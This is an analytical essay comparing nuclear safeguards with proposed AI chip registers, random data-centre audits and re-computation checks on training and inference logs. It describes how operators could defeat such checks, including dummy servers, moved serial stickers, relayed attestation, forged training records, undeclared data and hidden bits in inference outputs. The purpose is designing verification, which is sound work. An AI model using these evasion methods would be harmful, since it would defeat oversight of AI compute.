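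Georges Moussalli, one of the IAEA staff who worked on the Westinghouse trial, argued in 1996 that random inspections could reduce safeguards costs significantly even if nothing else changed. This was a forecast, and Sanborn and Lu report no measured saving from any of the three trials at fuel plants. The Westinghouse trial used 16 to 24 days of inspection in six months and gave about a 15% chance of detection. Nobody ran an alternative with the same chance of detection alongside it, so the trial doesn't show whether random inspections cost less.

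Sanborn and Lu give figures only for the savings from zone approaches. In South Korea in 1989, inspectors treated a fuel plant and the eight reactors it supplied as one accounting area, which roughly halved the inspection effort at the plant. This was an easy case because only two of the reactors had any fresh fuel in stock. Fishbone and Higinbotham had earlier calculated a saving of about 30% for a larger, hypothetical industry with one conversion plant, three fuel plants and 21 reactors.

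These figures don't show how much work a mailbox would save. A zone approach saves work because inspectors stop verifying shipments between plants in the same zone. A mailbox can let inspectors keep verifying those shipments with fewer trips, but someone still has to measure the uranium.

In 1988, J. T. Markin of Los Alamos found that inspectors could improve their chance of detection for the same effort by picking some plants or strata at random and skipping the rest. Distributing the work at random among all of them brought no such gain, because inspectors avoid overhead only when they skip a plant or stratum entirely. At a single plant, random inspection therefore saves the most when it lets inspectors make fewer trips and do more on each. The inspections at Westinghouse were very different, because they used small samples.

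The scheme also creates work for operators. Westinghouse staff filed data every day, and at each inspection they had to escort the inspectors and print a list of the stock. The holding period was the hardest part. The published accounts contain few complaints from operators, but when the holding period conflicted with the plant's operational needs, Westinghouse packed the fuel anyway.

Measurements can also interrupt production if the plant has to stop moving uranium while inspectors work. The IAEA's guide advises designers to include a suitable space for measuring from the start. It also recommends giving inspectors electronic stock lists before they arrive, so that the visit takes up less of the staff's time. For a surprise inspection, inspectors can have these lists in advance only if the operator files the data routinely.

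### Enrichment plants

Enrichment plants adopted unannounced inspections sooner than mailbox declarations. By 2006, unannounced visits to the cascade halls were routine, but Boyer and colleagues were still proposing the mailbox, which Gordon and Sanborn had designed for such a plant 22 years earlier.

Portsmouth is encouraging evidence for that proposal, though the work there was unusual for an enrichment plant. The plant was diluting uranium from a fixed set of cylinders that the operator had declared in advance. Aronson and Gordon's software could therefore start from a closed list, and the inspectors had to confirm that the plant emptied the cylinders on it. At a commercial plant, new cylinders arrive all the time, and inspectors also have to consider whether the operator left a cylinder off the list.

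## Declaring AI chips in advance and visiting data centres at random

An inspector at a commercial enrichment plant has no independent list of the cylinders that should be there. Such a list could exist for AI chips, because a handful of companies sell the most advanced ones and can record each chip's serial number. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a verification scheme based on such a list, citing the IAEA as a precedent. Governments would track specialised AI chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips each company owned. Because the scheme is meant to enforce rules on training AI models, inspectors would also read a record, stored on each sampled chip, of what it had computed.

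Four months later, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) proposed a simpler scheme in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but smugglers were getting round the restrictions. The scheme would require sellers to register each chip with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, and to report resales, losses and destroyed chips. Officials would then pick chips at random and check that the registered owner still had them. Most later proposals also concern smuggling. This is an easier problem than verifying a treaty between rivals, because the seller can refuse to supply anyone who won't accept inspections.

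### What the register would record

To work like a nuclear mailbox, a register would need each chip's serial number, type, owner, site and rack. The owner would file a new entry whenever one of these changed and could not withdraw the old one. The events correspond fairly well to those that Westinghouse declared in 1993:

| Fuel plant's mailbox | Chip register | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
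| Birth: a cylinder arrives or workers finish an assembly | Arrival: workers install the chip in a rack | The chipmaker's sales record |
| Change: the plant amends an item's figures | Correction, or a move to another rack | The chip's position when inspectors visit |
| Shipment: an assembly leaves | Transfer to another site or owner | The recipient's own entry |
| No close equivalent | Repair: the chip leaves for a workshop and returns, or a replacement comes | The workshop's records |
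| Death: workers feed a cylinder into the process or pack an assembly | Disposal: the owner scraps, destroys or loses the chip | The remains, if there are any |

Repairs and disposals are obvious ways to hide diverted chips. An operator could send 100 working chips to a colluding workshop and report a month later that they were beyond repair. The register should therefore list a repair as open until the workshop confirms that it has the chip, and inspectors should be able to see broken chips before anyone shreds them.

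In one respect chips are much easier to account for than uranium, because counting them involves no measurement error. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends away 500, it should have exactly 11,500. Someone has to explain even one missing chip, though the explanation may be a typing error.

### Availability, timing and transit

Chips have to meet the same three conditions as fuel assemblies: they must be available to inspect, declared before inspectors select what to check, and unaltered before the check. A fuel assembly may be gone in a week, but a chip normally stays in its rack for years, so inspectors can find it there on almost any date they choose. Chips are less available before installation and during later moves, when they are in lorries, warehouses and workshops.

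A holding period could cover some of these gaps. The owner of a running chip could declare a planned transfer a week ahead and leave the chip in its rack until then. This would cost little, because the chip could keep working. Holding new chips in a warehouse would be more expensive. If a $50,000 chip loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs about $27, and a week's delay for a shipment of 10,000 chips costs $1.9 million. It would make more sense to let the buyer install new chips at once, require a register entry within a day, and forbid any further move for a few weeks. During the journey, the register would have to rely on matching entries from the sender, the carrier and the recipient, with a deadline for arrival.

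Mailbox entries would need to be as prompt as they were at Westinghouse. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, proposed a slower rule for the United States. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that companies would notify BIS within a month of starting a transaction that changed the ownership or location of more than 100 controlled items, if it involved a foreign company or place. BIS would keep the notices in a database, which would help investigators trace a chip's history. But a month's delay is too long for a mailbox, because servers could cross several borders in that time. A smuggler could also avoid reporting by splitting an order into lots of 100 or fewer.

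The ban on alterations is harder to enforce at a data centre than at a fuel plant, because a few people with a lorry can move servers overnight. An owner with two data centres could use the same chips to fill gaps at both if it knew the order of the visits. To prevent this, inspectors could visit both on the same day, or seal the selected racks before checking them.

### Confirming that a chip is the right one

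Shavit's inspectors would first compare the chip's serial number with the one they had asked for. The maker often burns this number into the chip, so it can be read electronically as well as by eye, and it is better evidence of the chip's identity than a sticker on the case. The inspectors would then read the chip's activity record and look for signs of tampering.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder over the alleged diversion to China of $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The software company SoftwareSeni describes thousands of dummy servers, serial-number stickers moved with heat guns, and a fake warehouse set up for auditors. If these allegations are correct, an auditor who only counted the boxes and read the labels would have missed the diversion.

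An electronic check called attestation is harder to fool. The maker puts a secret key inside each chip. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's certificate. The operator's software may carry the messages, but it can't produce the signature without the key. Nvidia's monitoring service already uses attestation to confirm that the company's two latest generations of chips are authentic and their configuration is unaltered, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

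A dishonest operator could still forward the random number over the internet to the real chip in another country and send back its answer. To prevent this, the inspector can disconnect the server from the network or put the chip in a test machine the inspectors brought. Even then, someone may have extracted the key. Shavit writes that hardware-security specialists expect that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but that most such attacks leave damage an inspector would find. An attestation over the internet is therefore much weaker evidence than the same attestation made while an inspector has the chip in hand.

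All this assumes that the inspectors trust the chipmaker. American officials may accept Nvidia's certificates, but Chinese inspectors at an American data centre probably wouldn't. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker and an owner could collude to build a back door into the firmware, the chip's built-in software.

### How many chips or sites to check

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch one that had taken part in a forbidden training run. For a run that lasts a year, the annual sample is:

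n = log(1 − p) / log[1 − (K/C)(1 − e^(−fT))]

The company owns C chips and uses K of them for the run, and p is the detection probability. Each chip records a fingerprint of the model at random moments, f times a day on average, and each round of inspections covers T days. The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip recorded at least one fingerprint in those days. With an average of one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day round, that chance is about 95%.

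A training run of about 10^25 calculations would keep 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for a year. If the company owns 100,000 of these chips, each check has about a 0.3% chance of picking one used in the run, and inspectors need 771 checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting it. A run ten times as large would need about a tenth as many checks. Shavit estimated that catching the smaller run anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming there are 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

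Schneider and colleagues needed far fewer checks because they were looking for the theft of whole supercomputers. They estimated that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand, for less than $5 million. The arithmetic is plausible, because if smugglers have taken 2,000 of 4 million registered chips, 5,000 random checks have a 92% chance of picking at least one that its owner can't produce. But the budget allows less than $1,000 per check, so inspectors would have to check several chips on most trips or borrow staff. Schneider and colleagues suggested using the chipmakers' maintenance networks.

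The most detailed recent estimate of how many inspections would be needed, and at what cost, comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors accredited and supervised by BIS. The auditors would visit data centres at random, check that the number of servers matched expectations, and examine a few closely. About 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

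Most of the assumptions behind these results can be worked out from the figures. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each inspection costs about $3,000. That might pay for a local auditor to spend a day or two on site and write a report, but it is unlikely to cover flying in a team from another continent. The 0.005% figure implies a price of $50,000 per chip.

If visits are random and independent, a site escapes them all with probability e^(−v), where v is the average number of visits per site. A 95% chance of at least one visit therefore requires an average of about three. Auditors make 420 visits in six months, enough to average three at each of 140 sites, which would hold about 7,100 chips each. If auditors never visited the same site twice in six months, the same number of visits would give a 95% chance of a visit to each of about 440 sites, with 2,300 chips each. But after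 a visit, the site's owner would know that auditors would not return until the next round.

The table shows how the result changes from a baseline of 140 equal sites and independent visits. In every row, auditors have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion within six months.

| Assumption | Visits a month per million chips | Cost a year | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,100 chips per site, $3,000 per visit | 70 | $2.5 million | 0.005% |
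| 50,000 chips per site | 10 | $0.4 million | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 chips per site | 500 | $18 million | 0.04% |
| $30,000 per visit | 70 | $25 million | 0.05% |
| Each visit misses half of all diversions | 140 | $5 million | 0.01% |
| 1,000 chips per site, $30,000 per visit, half missed | 1,000 | $360 million | 0.7% |

Even the cost in the last row is less than 1% of the price of the chips, so Grunewald's conclusion that audits would be cheap for the industry holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. Keeping new chips idle in a warehouse for one week would cost about 0.4% of their price, some 75 times as much as a year of audits under the original assumptions.

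The 95% figure is less reliable than the cost estimate, because it applies to a chip picked at random, and smugglers can choose where to put their chips. Suppose 20 large data centres hold 970,000 of the million chips and 300 small ones hold 100 each. If auditors choose sites in proportion to their size, the large ones get about 20 visits each in six months, and the average chip has a 97% chance of a visit to its site. The chance at any one small site is about 4%. If a smuggler spread 2,000 chips over 20 of the small sites, auditors would have a 57% chance of visiting at least one of them. Giving every site an average of three visits in six months, whatever its size, would fix this. In this example that takes 160 visits a month and costs about $5.8 million a year, so neglecting small sites would save little money.

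Dummy servers are a more serious problem. A site with 7,100 chips, eight to a server, has nearly 900 servers. If a tenth of them are dummies and auditors open 20 at random, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With an average of three visits in six months, the chance of detection over that period is 93%. If only 1% of the servers are dummies, the chance falls to 18% per visit and 42% over six months. Auditors could improve these odds by running the electronic check on every server, as long as they could stop the operator from relaying the questions elsewhere.

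BIS has little capacity for such work. According to Grunewald, it makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls, and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The proposal therefore relies on private auditors, supervised by 6 to 14 BIS staff. Under this arrangement, the importer pays the firm that is supposed to catch its violations. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan, but it would need to repeat some of the audits itself to detect such failures.

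Another IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), is less favourable to visits. It describes on-site inspections as effective but costly, and would keep them for high-risk exports. The two reports can both be right, because a few thousand dollars per visit is trivial next to the price of a hall full of $50,000 chips, but thousands of visits would strain a small agency. Avellar writes that no system for accrediting private auditors existed as of July 2026.

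### Checking location from a distance

Avellar suggests using a cheaper check first and sending inspectors if the result looks odd. In this check, a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 400 km away. The chip's owner can make it seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

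IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, and suggests combining it with a central chip register. The register would list where each chip should be, and the timing measurements would check this every day instead of a few times a year. Avellar notes that the method reveals little about chips in transit or storage. It also depends on the secret key staying in the chip, which inspectors can confirm only by examining the chip itself.

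### Laws and company rules

In early December 2026, no American law required a chip register or random visits, but Congress was close to passing a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might include regular location checks, and obliged exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

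The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a softer version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for reporting unapproved moves and changes of end user, but the bill did not make location-tracking technology compulsory. The reporting rules could become the start of a register. The committee's text also lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that owners could move incriminating equipment before a visit they expected. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the department could address it by requiring random dates.

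In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

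Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that a US bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. A separate bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate passed that bill in May 2026, and it was moving to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers would complement random visits well, since an employee who has seen colleagues move the labels could tell inspectors which servers to open.

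Nvidia has moved faster than Congress. Its Fleet Intelligence service collects data, including each chip's location, from a program that customers install on their servers. The service began as a voluntary tool for managing data centres, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that a smuggler could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, so that they could show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. It also plans physical checks after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the service covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Grunewald cites an estimate that smugglers probably took more than 100,000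 advanced chips into China in 2024 alone, though Epoch AI, a research group that has studied the trade, stresses that the amount of undetected smuggling is highly uncertain.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how the audits will confirm location. It is also checking its own customers. Investigators in the United States and Singapore have spent more than a year looking into suspected diversion by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. He may well be right, but a seller's count of a valued customer's chips can't replace an independent one, and a count on one date can't show where the chips were a month earlier.

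### Closed doors and trade secrets

Random visits need the consent of the country where the chips are. In the export-control proposals, the seller gets this consent by refusing to supply more chips to countries that don't allow inspections. This gives the seller little leverage over chips that have already arrived, and none over chips a country makes itself. Even the existing checks are difficult to keep up. Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, describes a Commerce Department audit which found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

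Rivals would each have to open their own data centres in return for access to the other's. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles because it wanted assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. That is reasonable if the parties have agreed in advance on what counts as a refusal. Otherwise, a visit blocked by a visa dispute could be mistaken for one.

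Data-centre operators, like the owners of centrifuge plants, worry that inspectors will learn more than they need to. Inspectors who walk through the building may see how an operator connects and cools its chips. Shavit proposes removing the storage drives from the selected servers, then taking the servers to a neutral site for inspection. This keeps inspectors out of the building but gives the operator time to tamper with a server on the way out, so someone would have to seal it first. It also prevents inspectors from counting the racks.

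The register is sensitive because it shows how much computing power a company or country has and where. An operator could submit a cryptographic commitment to each entry, a short digital fingerprint that fixes the entry's content without revealing it, and disclose only the entries that inspectors select at random. The inspectors would still learn the number of entries. The operator could hide that number by adding blank entries, but inspectors would then waste some of their selections on blanks and would have no total to compare with the chipmakers' sales.

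## Logging AI workloads and re-running a sample of them

A chip register can show that 10,000 chips are in the right racks, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. For that, inspectors need a workload log, which records which jobs ran on which chips, when, and with what code, data and results. Because the operator writes the log, it has to commit to the entries before it knows which ones will be checked, as at a fuel plant. The verifier, perhaps a treaty body or a rival government, then tests some entries by re-computation, which means running the logged work again to see whether it gives the logged result.

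### A training run in the mailbox

Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 20,000 chips. Developers routinely save a model's state, meaning all its internal numbers at one moment, so that they can restart after a crash. This company saves the state every hour, which divides the run into 720 segments. A workload mailbox might then work like this:

1. Before the run starts, the company declares what the job is, which chips it will use, and with what code, data and settings.
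2. Every hour, it lodges short digital fingerprints of the model's new state and of the data it used in that hour.
3. Some days later, the verifier picks segments at random. One of them is hour 412.
4. The company takes the states it saved at the end of hours 411 and 412, with the code and data used between them, to a computing facility that both sides trust.
5. The facility checks that the files match the fingerprints, runs the hour again from the earlier state, and compares the result with the later one.

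If the company secretly trained on something else during hour 412, the re-run should end at a different state. Inference segments are much smaller. Each might be one customer's request, logged with the model version, the settings and the answer.

### Fingerprints that fix a file without revealing it

The fingerprint in this scheme is a cryptographic commitment. A standard method called SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The string for a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so a company that has lodged the string for "hello" can't later claim that the original file was "Hello".

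Nobody can work out the file from its string, but they can guess what the file says and check the guess. If an entry could only be "training" or "inference", the verifier could compute both strings and see which one matched. The company therefore adds a long random number to each entry before computing its string, and reveals the number only if the verifier picks that entry.

A company with a million entries can lodge a single string that fixes them all. It combines the entries' strings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. To prove later that an entry was included, the company shows the entry and about 20 of the intermediate strings. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks in which independent operators run AI models for other people, uses commitments of this type and draws its random sample only after all of them are in.

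A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since the company lodged it. If the file was already false at that point, only re-computation can expose the falsehood.

### Declaring a job before it runs, or recording it afterwards

The two filings in the example protect against different kinds of cheating. The advance declaration prevents the company from inventing an innocent history for a model it has already trained. Without it, the company could start a sham run from numbers very close to the finished model's and claim it chose them at random. It could also arrange harmless training data in an order that steers the sham run towards the finished model.

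*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to block both tricks. The company computes a fingerprint of its whole dataset and uses it to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one item in the dataset changes the weights and the order in ways the company can't predict.

The company can't declare its results in advance, so it has to commit to them soon after each segment, before the verifier selects which ones to check. Otherwise, a company that claimed to use a large model but answered customers with a small one could run the large model on just the 300 requests the verifier picks and hand over those results. Submitting fingerprints of the original answers beforehand prevents this, because the new answers won't match them.

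*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would use both filings. When an operator loads a job onto its chips, it labels the job as training or inference and states where the model and data will sit in memory. Software on the chips then checks the claim or keeps a signed record for later. An operator can't declare customers' questions before they arrive, but it can declare the model that will answer them. Neither filing reveals a job that the operator leaves out of the log.

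### Stored files instead of a holding period

A fuel plant has to delay a shipment to keep an assembly available for inspection, whereas an AI company can release its model or send its answer at once and keep a copy of the files. Storing the copy therefore replaces the residence time.

Baker and colleagues estimated that keeping usage data from inference for a month would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. They assumed a 2-terabyte drive at $90 and a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

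Training takes more space. If each saved state in the 30-day run fills 14 terabytes, which is plausible for a model with a trillion parameters, the 720 states need about 10,000 terabytes. At the same price per terabyte, the drives cost about $450,000. Renting 20,000 chips for 30 days at $2 an hour each costs $28.8 million, so storage adds about 1.6% to the cost of the run. Saving the state every minute would require $27 million of drives, almost as much as the run itself, though the company could reuse the drives.

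The verifier has to draw its sample before the company deletes the files. This is easier than timing a visit to a fuel plant, since the verifier can send its selection electronically every day. The verifier also has to treat a missing file as a failed check, with a small allowance for broken drives. Otherwise the company could avoid detection by deleting the files for any segment it had falsified.

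A saved model state is weaker evidence than a stored fuel assembly, because an inspector can confirm that the uranium exists by measuring the assembly, while the saved file could contain invented numbers. Choi and colleagues therefore require that running the declared job produces the recorded result, and that the company had no practical way to create a false record that would pass the same test.

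Re-running a job tests whether it gives the recorded result, but can't by itself show that the code does the kind of work it is claimed to do. For example, Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that finds the finished model hidden in its data and copies it into place. The re-run would match the log even though no training had happened. To prevent this, they suggest that the verifier require the code to be structured like a normal training program, with separate parts for each step, and run each part with access only to the files it needs. They list many other checks that might expose a forgery, but say it is unclear which would be sufficient.

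### How many segments to re-run

If a share p of the log is false and the verifier re-runs k segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of segments are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The result is the same for a log of a hundred thousand segments or a hundred billion, because each draw has a 1% chance of hitting a false one. If only 0.1% of segments are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

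The size of the log matters if a treaty forbids any training run above a fixed size, just as the size of a fuel plant matters when inspectors look for a fixed amount of uranium. A run of 10^25 calculations is 1% of a log that covers 10^27, but 0.01% of one that covers 10^29. Finding it in the larger log takes about 30,000 checks.

The formula also assumes that segments are about the same size. If the operator decides what counts as one entry, it can hide a huge job among many small ones. Suppose a log lists 1,000 jobs, one of which used half the computing. A verifier that picks 300 jobs at random from the list has a 70% chance of missing it. If the verifier instead picks a random chip and a random minute and asks for the job that was running then, each draw has a 50% chance of landing on the big job.

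The checks must also be reliable. If a re-run detects only half of the false segments it checks, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection, and the verifier needs about 600 to reach 95%. If a re-run wrongly rejects 1% of honest segments, an honest operator will fail about three of its 300 checks.

For a single training run, even 300 checks can require a lot of computing. In the 30-day example, 1% of the log is about seven hours, and the verifier would have to re-run about 250 of the 720 hours, or 35% of the original computing, for a 95% chance of checking at least one of those seven. If the company saved the training state every minute, 300 checks would take only five hours, but storage would be very expensive.

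Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company re-runs a selected hour on its own chips, saving the state every minute, and the verifier re-runs only some of those minutes. If the original record of the hour was false, the company has to put a false step somewhere in the new one. Random checks could easily miss one bad minute out of 60, so the verifier would also need to look for a sudden jump in the model's numbers.

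The same trade-off applies to records of network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives the extreme case of one fingerprint for a whole month of traffic. The verifier would store almost nothing, but checking that fingerprint would mean repeating a month's work.

### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Even when the operator is honest, two runs of the same job often give slightly different numbers because computers round. A verifier that required a re-run to match the log exactly would therefore often reject accurate logs.

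The order in which an AI chip adds numbers affects the result, because the chip rounds as it goes. If a chip kept only three significant digits and added 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it would round 1,004 to 1,000 twice and get 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among many small processors. The order in which they combine the parts depends on the type of chip, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together.

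A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change as well. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always picking the likeliest token, and produced 80 different answers.

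Small differences can build up over millions of training steps, but training can be made reproducible. Baker and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic equipment, which repeats every calculation in the same order. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore makes too strong a claim when it describes training as "inherently non-reproducible" because of these differences. A verifier also doesn't need the whole run to repeat. Each re-run begins from a saved state, so differences can build up over only one segment.

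### Experiments on training records

The basic method of checking a training run predates the idea of a workload mailbox. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces it to "proof-of-learning", in which a developer regularly logs the model's state and the data it is using, and a verifier replays parts of the run. Other researchers soon found ways to forge these logs.

Choi and colleagues tried to detect the forgeries. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved its state every 1,000. They would accept a re-run of a segment if its final state was close to the logged one, relative to how far the model's state had moved during that segment. Re-running every segment would take too much compute, so they also looked for a less demanding test that could cover them all.

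The test works because a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. If a saved state is no better than usual at predicting the data that supposedly produced it, the developer probably didn't use that data. Running this test on 1% of the data in each segment and checking the order of the data together took about 1.3% as much computing as the original run, not including any re-running.

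| Forgery | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining two different runs into one record | A sudden jump in the model's numbers, and no trace of the earlier data after the join |
| Inventing intermediate states to smooth over the jump | The invented states had no advantage on their supposed data |
| Leaving out some of the declared data | A weaker advantage on that segment's data, even when only 5% was missing |
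| Training on extra, undeclared data | An unusually large change in the model, then a mismatch when the segment was re-run |

Leaving some training data undeclared is the most worrying forgery for a treaty. The test that uses little compute can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which data to try. Re-running a training segment exposed even a 5% addition of computer code to the declared text. But an operator that adds a modest amount of data to only a few segments may go undetected, since the verifier probably won't re-run those. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could miss small changes that give a model a hidden behaviour.

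Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The developer therefore can't finalize the training data before training starts. This gap matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the new data, but this proposal is untested.

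*OVIG* (2026) describes a more recent way to deal with rounding in training. The developer commits to its saved states, and the verifier then replays randomly chosen intervals, possibly on different chips. The verifier compares the gradients, which are the adjustments that training makes to the model at each step, and accepts differences up to a limit set from honest runs. The method suits a verifier that can't obtain the developer's exact equipment, but a developer could still make changes small enough to stay within the limit.

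### Approximate checks on inference

Karvonen and colleagues set out to check inference without requiring identical numbers. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, using a seed that determines the random choices. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token, and in the experiments they did so more than 98% of the time. For each mismatch, the verifier measures how far the provider's token was from being the one the verifier would pick, then averages this over many tokens.

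The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and others contained a deliberate fault. The researchers judged the method by how well it separated the two groups while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest batches.

The method could detect within 300 tokens that a provider had secretly stored the model's numbers in a less precise 4-bit format, a common way to save money. Compressing only the model's working memory, which also saves money, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating it.

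The method was weaker when the honest set-ups varied more. With the largest model and two types of chip, the standard version could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting. One honest software package also differed from the others by about as much as one of the deliberate faults, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Leaving it out was reasonable for an experiment, but under a treaty the two sides would have to agree on which differences count as honest, and an operator would have good reason to argue for a generous limit.

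The verifier can get stronger evidence from the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes fingerprints of these calculations that take up less than a thousandth of the space the calculations would, and that tolerate changes in the order of the sums. Karvonen and colleagues developed a version that detected the 4-bit format from two tokens. They warn that such fingerprints don't prove the model generated the text, because a provider could run any text it liked through the right model and produce a valid fingerprint.

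### Exact checks on inference

An approximate check leaves some room for cheating. Suppose an operator can choose freely between two tokens 2% of the time without raising suspicion. If the service generates a trillion tokens a day, the operator could use those choices to send out 20 billion hidden bits a day, or 2.5 gigabytes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes that statistical checks can limit such hidden messages but can't eliminate them.

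Experiments by Karvonen and colleagues show that enough tokens usually separate an honest disagreement from a dishonest one. *EigenAI* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it claims that even one bit of difference makes the two impossible to tell apart. Still, an exact match would make disputes much easier to settle.

The usual objection to exact checks is that they slow the model down. One way to get identical results is to force the chip to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and Cankaya reports that an early version of this cut output by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) criticises this approach as more restrictive than necessary. It proposes letting the model generate tokens at normal speed, then checking them in a repeatable way before the user sees them and going back if they don't match. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own fixed-order software has minimal overhead.

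Cankaya found that an operator may not need to change its software at all. In tests on Nvidia chips, two ordinary inference programs gave identical results every time, as long as the conditions stayed the same. Even separate chips of the same model, rented from different companies, agreed exactly. The exceptions came from software that adds partial sums in whatever order they happen to finish, which Cankaya calls rare in modern inference programs. To make an exact re-run possible, the log needs five things besides the input and any random seed:

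- the type of chip
- the exact model, in the number format the operator used
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The rounding errors then act as a signature of the chips and software. If the operator lied about either, the re-run would probably not match.

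The verifier doesn't need the same chips to re-run a workload. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (*Hawkeye*, 2026) and Cankaya both studied how an auditor could repeat an AI chip's work on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's program copied every rounding step of a 4-billion-parameter model. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared.

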